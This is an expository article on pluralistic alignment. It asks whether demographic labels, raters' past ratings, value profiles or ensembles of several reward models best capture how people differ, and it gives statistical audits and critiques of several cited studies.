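The kind of question may matter too. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tested this on American and German surveys in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*. They hypothesise that describing a person helps most when people's answers vary a lot, because when nearly everyone agrees, the model's default answer is usually right and a description can only make it worse. Earlier text-labelling studies that they cite found nearly the opposite, with descriptions working better when raters agreed.

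For survey questions without ordered answers, they measure variation by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. A 95:5 split scores 0.29 and a 60:40 split scores 0.97. But high entropy doesn't make an age label useful if every age group splits the same way. A company should therefore report results separately for questions on which people agree, questions that divide people within each group, and questions on which the groups differ.

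### Matching the spread of views

For choices between two answers, the first check on the spread is calibration. Across comparisons where the model predicts that 60% of older people will choose the blunt answer, about 60% of a fresh sample of older people should choose it. A model trained only on the majority's choices will often fail this test because it predicts 90% or more.

Calibration doesn't show whether a group is divided or undecided, but the earlier test with ten comparisons per person does. Suppose the model predicts 60% for each comparison. If its one set of scores described every older person, the number of blunt choices per person would vary by chance alone, with variance

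m × p(1 − p) = 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4

where m is the number of comparisons. In a group firmly split 60:40, the variance would be 24. Dividing the observed variance by the predicted one gives 1 when the group's members differ only by chance and 10 when they are firmly split. The company can calculate this ratio from the fresh sample without training anything.

People who share demographics differ a good deal. Fröhling and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Hwang and colleagues in which pairs of people with the same basic demographics typically scored around 0.5 for agreement, where 1 is perfect.

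Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tried to reproduce this variation when predicting how whole countries answer survey questions. Their method needs no survey answers for training. It works in three stages:

1. **Build the groups.** A language model decides which of education, religion and ethnicity matter for the question, and the method adds age and gender. It then lists the possible combinations and removes implausible ones.
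2. **Generate several views per group.** A language model invents a typical member of each group and writes one to three opinions that such a person might hold.
3. **Predict and average.** A language model answers the question from each point of view, and the method averages these predictions within each group and then across groups.

They then removed one component at a time. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance from the countries' real answers, where 0 is a perfect match. (With two options and base-2 logarithms, the distance between a 50:50 split and an 80:20 split is 0.27.)

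| Version | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |
| Same attributes for every question | 0.289 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.289 |
| Several views, no groups | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
| Groups, one view each | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.385 | 0.396 |

Giving each group a single view hurt performance most with all four models. Using several views without any groups predicted a country's answers better than using groups with one view each, so variety mattered more than demographic labels. On a smaller set of questions about health and the environment, using the same attributes every time hurt performance most. Mistral-7B was unusual there in doing best with one view per group.

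Using several views may help partly because averaging the answers spreads out the predicted probabilities, even if the views are invented. A language model answering from one point of view often puts nearly all its probability on one option. Wu and colleagues reply that the method's predictions stayed concentrated on questions where the real answers were also concentrated. This makes indiscriminate spreading less likely, but it doesn't show that members of the group hold these views.

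They therefore checked the groups directly against the answers of individual survey respondents, which were available for 79% of the group predictions. With several views per group, the average distance from a group's real answers was 0.267, compared with 0.381 with one view. This is better evidence than a match for the whole country, where errors about different groups can cancel out. But both versions used the same groups, so the comparison shows only the benefit of using several views. To test the labels, the researchers would also have to compare each group's prediction with other groups' answers. The real answers may also be noisy, since a survey of 1,000 people divided among 32 groups, the average number here, would leave about 31 people in each.

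Another result suggests the group predictions aren't accurate yet. If they were, weighting groups by their true size would reproduce the country's answers exactly. But for Qwen2.5-7B, giving every group equal weight worked slightly better, with a distance of 0.268 compared with 0.275 when weighting by size. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for larger groups. The sizes may also be wrong, because the method estimates them by multiplying census shares. If half a country's people are women and a third have degrees, it assumes that a sixth are women with degrees. As in ecological inference, the separate totals aren't enough to confirm this.

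### An audit of one published case

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings and then trained models for particular groups, so their study shows how the checks apply in practice. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts related to gender, scoring each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. This gave 27,375 ratings.

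| Check | What the study did |
|---|---|
| Many raters, few labels each | Yes |
| Rater-level uncertainty | In the analysis of ratings, but not in the comparison of trained models |
| Held-out raters | None described |
| Shuffled group labels | None described |
| Own group against other group | None described; an AI system judged the trained models |

The analysis of ratings is fairly sound. It includes a random intercept for each participant, and several group differences remain. Men rated answers as less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did, as did Black participants compared with White participants.

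Ali and colleagues write that men found the answers 18% less toxic, but the 18% is a reduction in odds, from an odds ratio of 0.821. If 30% of women called an answer toxic, about 26% of men would. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 28% lower odds. Their abstract also gives the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness as 27.9%, but that is the figure for sensitivity. The figure for emotional awareness is 27.1%.

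Of the 70 demographic coefficients in the regressions, seven are significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four. A correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5% would keep five of the seven and drop both results for conservatives.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate versions of seven language models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers:

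| Training data compared | Quality | Difference in score (0 to 1) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.046 | 0.001 |

They conclude that the models reliably encoded the groups' preferences, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The p-values come from pooling the seven language models, which all learned from the same participants. Agreement among the models suggests the result doesn't depend on the choice of language model, but it can't show that another 138 Black participants, the number in this study, would have produced the same difference.

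The groups also rated different sets of answers, because each participant saw five drawn at random from 1,761. The Black participants supplied 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If the White participants' training data were the same size, only about a third of the answers rated by one group would also appear in the other's data. Some of the difference between the trained models could therefore come from the answers they were trained on. The White participants may also have included many more Germans, which would make it hard to separate the effect of race from the effects of country and language.

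Memorisation of individual raters is less of a concern, because nobody rated any one quality more than five times. But the models may have learned how generously a group rates instead of what it prefers. Conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings produced answers that GPT-4o-mini scored lower. This could be because generous raters give a model fewer examples of what to avoid. Generosity cancels out when one person chooses between two answers, but here the same person would rarely have rated two answers to the same prompt.

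GPT-4o-mini's scores don't measure what any group wants, so they can't show which explanation is right. Two human experts checked 50 of the answers and agreed with the scores 85% of the time, which supports using GPT-4o-mini to judge toxicity and emotional awareness in general. It is still unknown whether Black participants would prefer the answers of the model trained on Black participants' ratings.

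The study's evidence about the spread of views within a group has a similar gap. Members of the same group agreed only moderately about toxicity, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. In a separate experiment, training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's rating. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to preserving disagreement. But training on the average rating reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much, even though averaging also leaves only one label per answer. Less toxic answers also don't show that a model reproduces the range of views among its raters.

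Two additions would let the study test whether what the models learned holds for each group. The researchers could divide the existing participants into random groups of the same sizes, train models on those groups' ratings, and see how often the scores differ by 0.046 or more. This would need no new data and would account for both the choice of participants and the differences between the texts they rated. The researchers could also show the trained models' answers to new Black and White participants and ask which answers they prefer. The original participants cost about $6,000, so 400 new ones at the same rate would cost about $2,200.

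## Choosing between group labels, individual ratings and value descriptions

An age label can pass all of these tests and still be a poor choice of input for a reward model, because the company has alternatives. It could give the model some of Ruth's past choices or a description of her values. It could also drop labels and only try to reproduce how people's choices are split.

| What the model uses | What it can predict | What it costs | What it exposes |
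|---|---|---|---|
| A group label | The group's average or split | Many raters from every group | Attributes such as age or religion |
| A person's past ratings | That person's choices | Ratings from every user | A record of those ratings |
| A description of a person's values | That person's choices, usually less well | The same ratings, or an interview | A readable account of the person's beliefs |
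| Several reward functions, no labels | The population's split | Several raters per comparison, and several models | Nothing about who holds which view |

### How value profiles work

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared the first three options on the same data. Its value profiles are short lists of what a rater seems to believe, such as "High tolerance for offensive language" or "Discomfort with stereotyping". One language model, the encoder, writes the profile from some of a rater's past ratings. Another, the decoder, uses the profile to predict how the rater will judge other items. The researchers fine-tuned the decoder but not the encoder, partly to keep the profiles readable.

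To measure how much a description tells the decoder, they trained one decoder with it and another without it, then compared the two:

usable information = (average loss without the description) − (average loss with it)

The loss is the negative natural log of the probability the decoder gave to the rater's actual answer. A gain of 0.1 nats means that this probability is typically about 11% higher.

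In each of five random held-out-rater splits, half the raters supplied the training data and the other half supplied the test data. For each test rater, the decoder received a profile or examples based on some of that person's ratings and had to predict the rest.

The table gives the usable information, in nats, for the three large datasets with human raters: one wave of the OpinionQA surveys, a sample of the toxicity dataset that Fleisig and colleagues used, and a larger version of DICES.

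| What the decoder received | OpinionQA | Toxicity | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demographic attributes | 0.128 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Best single attribute | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| One past rating | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Eight past ratings | 0.117 | 0.069 | 0.089 |
| Value profile | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Up to 32 past ratings (16 for DICES) | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.105 |

Past ratings did best on all three. On toxicity and DICES, a single past rating gave the decoder more information than everything the dataset recorded about the rater's background. Much the same 18 background facts had helped a great deal in Fleisig and colleagues' experiment, where most test raters had probably supplied training data too. In the toxicity data here, they added almost nothing for new raters, which makes memorisation a more likely explanation of the earlier gain. The experiments differ, however, because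 Sorensen and colleagues used only 864 raters and reduced the ratings to two levels.

They report that, on their four large datasets, profiles kept 71% to 76% of the information in past ratings for the three in the table and 94% for the fourth, ValuePrism. ValuePrism's "raters" are stated values, rights and duties instead of people, so value descriptions suit it unusually well. The percentages may also be slightly too high, because the encoder apparently read all the ratings set aside for a person, while the decoder that worked from examples saw at most 32.

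The quality of a profile depends on the encoder, the model that writes it. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote these profiles. On DICES, profiles written by two smaller models led to worse predictions than using no information about the rater.

There is less evidence for reward models. Past toxicity ratings partly reveal how strict a rater is, but strictness doesn't affect which of two answers the rater prefers. The only dataset of choices between chatbot answers was PRISM, with about 8,000 ratings. On PRISM, profiles added 0.020 nats, eight past ratings 0.009 and all demographics 0.005, with margins of error on the underlying losses of 0.004 to 0.008. Past ratings may well add more than profiles, and profiles more than demographics, for such choices too, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

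### Why political labels worked

OpinionQA is the exception, because its demographic attributes together predicted slightly better than value profiles did. Nearly all of their predictive power came from politics. Ideology provided 0.091 nats of information and party 0.069, compared with 0.022 for religion, 0.004 for race and 0.002 each for sex and education. Ideology alone gave the decoder more information than four of the person's past answers did.

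A shortage of raters can't explain the weak attributes here. The decoder learned from about 5,000 of the dataset's roughly 10,000 respondents, far more people than in the experiments of *Beyond Demographics*. With that many, it should have picked up any sizeable effect of race or sex on these questions. Ideology worked because it is close to what the survey asks about. Someone who calls herself conservative has already summarised many of her opinions, whereas most of them can't be inferred from her age or sex. In that sense ideology is halfway between a group label and a value description.

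A company can therefore expect a label to help when it describes a person's views on the matter in question. "Prefers plain speaking about illness" would probably predict reactions to blunt answers much better than "over 65". Even with ideology, though, the decoder got only 59.2% of individual answers right, up from 52.0% without it. The test respondents were new, but they answered the same 77 questions as the training respondents, so the result doesn't show that the label would help with new questions.

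### Grouping raters by their ratings

Instead of choosing groups in advance, a developer can look for people who judge alike. Sorensen and colleagues did this with value profiles:

1. They picked 100 profiles at random as candidates.
2. For each rater, they calculated how well the decoder would predict the person's past ratings if it used each candidate.
3. They searched for the two, four or eight profiles that gave the best predictions overall when every rater used the best-fitting one.
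4. They assigned each new rater to a cluster in the same way, using some of that person's own ratings.

Raters don't need to have judged the same items, which many clustering methods require.

On DICES, two clusters provided 0.064 nats of information, compared with 0.002 for country, the best demographic grouping. On OpinionQA, four clusters provided 0.109 nats, compared with 0.091 for ideology. On the toxicity data, two clusters did slightly worse than no information, but four provided 0.029 nats, compared with 0.010 for the importance of religion in the rater's life.

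The comparison gives the clusters an advantage because assigning a person to one requires that person's own ratings. An OpinionQA respondent gave about 73 answers, and the method used about half of them on average, while a demographic label takes one question. The clusters show that better groupings exist, but a company can't use them for someone who has just signed up and has no ratings yet.

The clusters show where demographic categories match how people actually disagree. On OpinionQA, one of the two clusters consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and the other mostly of liberals, although the method had no access to anyone's ideology. On DICES, the four clusters cut across every demographic category. With two clusters, the main difference was general sensitivity to toxicity, and those clusters kept 60% of the usable information. Much of this difference would disappear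 in data consisting of choices between answers, which is a reason for caution when training on such data.

### Several reward functions and no labels

A developer who only wants to represent disagreement may not need to know anything about the raters. The method that Halpern and colleagues propose, which trains several reward models so that they split as people do, uses no group labels and no rater identities. They call a set of models pairwise calibrated if this error is small:

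error = average of (share of models preferring y₁ − share of people preferring y₁)²

If 60% of people prefer the blunt answer, a single model that always chooses the majority answer has an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Two equally weighted models that disagree have an error of 0.01, and five that split three to two in favor of the blunt answer have an error of 0.

To build the set, they train one model on the observed shares and the next on the remaining error, then adjust the weights and repeat. They tested sets of up to eight models on four datasets, one of which uses scores from other reward models instead of human judgements. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model that predicts one winner per comparison instead of a share. That baseline is easy to beat, though, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on every choice can also predict a 60% share. The advantage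 of the set is that each model represents one consistent point of view, so separate chatbots trained on each can preserve the split that a single chatbot tends to lose.

The models in the set don't correspond to real people or groups. Suppose 60% of people prefer blunt answers to gentle ones, and 60% prefer short answers to long ones. The share who want both could be anything from 20% to 60%, and sets of models at either extreme would fit the data perfectly. This is the same problem as inferring a table's cells from its totals. Halpern and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true mixture from such data and aim only to find a set that fits.

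Their method also needs several raters for each comparison, which many preference datasets don't have. With four raters and a true split of 60:40, the observed share is typically off by 24 percentage points. They prove that this noise adds the same amount to every set's expected error, so training can still find a good set given enough comparisons.

Reproducing a group's split in preferences doesn't serve its individual members well. Suppose 60% of users firmly prefer one chatbot and 40% prefer another. Assigning the chatbots at random in those proportions disappoints 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of users on average, more than the 40% who would be disappointed if everyone got the majority's choice. To do better, the company has to let people choose their chatbot or learn what each of them likes.

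### Reward models for one person

Personalised reward models try to learn this from each user's history. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, describe a model that reads some of a user's past choices, writes a description of the person and a list of scoring criteria, and then scores new answers against those criteria. They tested it on a part of PRISM selected for hard cases where personalisation should matter. All of these versions use Llama 3.1 8B:

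| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Prompted model, nothing about the user | 52.0% |
| Prompted model with demographics | 53.0% |
| Prompted model with past choices | 56.2% |
| GPO, adapted to individuals | 57.3% |
| One ordinary reward model for everyone | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 scorings | 68.1% |

The ordinary reward model receives no information about the user, yet it beat GPO and two other personalised methods. Preferences that people share still account for most of the accuracy. P-GenRM's advantage is two points, and some of that may come from reasoning about the answers before scoring them.

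The best version combined 16 scorings based on the user's own preferences with eight based on those of similar users. When Zhang and colleagues used only the eight from similar users, accuracy fell to 57.7%, well below that of the model for everyone. Since even people with similar preferences were a poor substitute for the user, people who share only an age group are unlikely to be better.

A model can also read a user's history without learning the user's taste from it. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in users' histories, which gave each user the opposite preferences. Models that read the history in their prompt kept about 86% of their correct predictions unchanged. The history had raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on test data was only 53%. The researchers suspect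 that such models pick up cues like the questions a user has asked before. If so, the model is again memorising users, with the history serving much like a rater ID.

Their alternative changes some of the model's weights for each user:

W(user) = W(shared) + η · v · Σ (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here k is the model's internal summary of an answer, v is a direction linked to higher scores, and η sets the size of each step. Answers that resemble the user's past favourites then score higher, and swapping the labels exactly reverses the adjustment. In the swap test, 78% of correct predictions changed. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 75% on three datasets, compared with 49% to 58% for an ordinary reward model. But the users in all three datasets were artificial, and real people are less consistent. The datasets' creators built these users' preferences from answer qualities or from other reward models.

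The higher figure in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also needs care, because the models in this comparison received no information about the user. The best score was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash, on pairs in which one answer follows a user's personal criteria and the other avoids them. The models could beat chance because personal criteria overlap with what most people want, and human checkers found the rejected answers a little less helpful in general. Adding the user's raw history lowered accuracy. Turning the history into a list of likely criteria first mostly recovered the loss and sometimes improved on the original score.

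All these methods depend on users' histories, which are short in practice. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which adapts a shared reward model to new users, dropped PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations and still had only about six per person. In one test, *EXACT* (2026) trained separate reward adapters for ten PRISM users with about 20 comparisons each. Accuracy was between 50% and 59%, depending on the underlying model. Twenty comparisons are too few to train one person's model from scratch, so a personalised model has to learn mostly from other people's data.

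### Reasons to keep groups

When Ruth first opens the assistant, she has no history, so a group label is better than nothing, provided the company treats it as a starting guess. Partial pooling gives the rate at which her own ratings should replace it. With the figures from the earlier examples, the weight on Ruth's own average after m ratings is m/(m + 4), which is 20% after one rating, 50% after four and 83% after 20. A single rating with no age label reduces the error variance to 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the age label alone, so the label is hardly worth collecting from someone willing to answer one question.

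Audits are a stronger reason to collect group labels. An auditor can't tell whether a model serves Muslims worse than Christians without knowing which raters are Muslim and which are Christian. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often nine reward models agreed with PRISM participants, grouped by nine attributes. The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion and 1 to 6 for gender, depending on the model.

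These gaps may overstate the problem. Among ten religious categories, some of them tiny, the largest difference would be sizeable by chance alone, and the significance tests appear to treat comparisons as independent even though each person supplied many. The remedy is a better audit, with more people from the small groups. Checking accuracy across clusters of similar users is not an adequate substitute. Zhang and colleagues found that P-GenRM's accuracy was about the same averaged over clusters as over all comparisons, which shows that it doesn't work only for the largest clusters, but it could still be less accurate for older people within every cluster.

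A group may also have a claim to be represented as a group. An association of deaf people might want a say in how an assistant talks about deafness, even if deaf people disagree about it and hearing status explains only 1% of the variance in ratings. The claim is about who should decide, so a low share of variance can't refute it. A reward model that averages the choices of 30 crowdworkers who ticked "deaf" can't satisfy it either. The association would need a way to agree on a position, and the developer would need to ask for it.

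### Reasons against them

Sorensen and colleagues rate the risk of stereotyping as high for models that give each group a single answer and lower for models that reproduce a group's full distribution. They argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse, because people can reflect on their values and change them, but don't choose their birthplace or, often, their economic opportunities. A user can also read a value profile and correct it, which they can't do with a set of weights.

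Neither group labels nor value descriptions are clearly better for privacy. Group labels require people to reveal attributes such as religion or ethnicity. But a value profile may reveal more, and people may not realise what they have disclosed. The OpinionQA clusters separated liberals from conservatives even though nobody was asked about politics. The profile may also be wrong, since several sets of values can explain the same ratings and the encoder may infer the wrong one. Interviews would give people more control over what they disclose, and storing only a cluster number would reveal less than a full profile. For an audit, the company can ask a panel of consenting testers for their demographics instead of asking all its users.

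Then there is the matter of who draws the boundaries. In the audit by Li and colleagues, the United Kingdom is one location and Africa is another. An average for Africa could hide larger differences than the one between the two. A company that sets its boundary at 65 puts a working lawyer and a woman of 95 in the same group, and may get a different result with a boundary at 75. Clustering only moves the decision. Someone still chooses the number of clusters and the candidate profiles, and a language model writes the descriptions. (The appendix on value profiles prints the same cluster descriptions for OpinionQA as for DICES, apparently by mistake.)

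### Which claim each use needs

An audit needs a claim about group averages, namely that the model agrees less often with the average member of one group than with that of another. The company should record demographics for the people in the test, sample enough people from each group and calculate the margin of error by person. The reward model itself doesn't need a group label. The company should publish each group's level of agreement as well as the gap, because the gap can also close when the model serves every group badly. Li and colleagues' repair method narrowed one model's average gap from 5.5 points to 3.1, but the model lost between 5 and 11 points on four tests of general quality.

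Setting a policy for a population, such as the default style for a company's million customers, requires knowing how views are distributed. If most people are undecided, either default will do. If 40% firmly dislike the winning style, the company should offer a choice. It can find out which is the case by collecting repeated comparisons from a representative sample. A set of pairwise calibrated models could then represent the split without storing anyone's group. The company should use group labels only if it intends to treat groups differently, and it then needs the distribution of views within each group.

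To serve one person, the company needs information about that person, and should get it by asking or from the person's own choices. Until then, it can use a group label, preferably one relevant to the preference it is estimating. In the running example, people over 65 rate blunt answers 0.1 above the overall average. If Ruth rates her first blunt answer one point below that average, the estimate for her drops to 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.12, and the assistant should already lean towards gentler answers.
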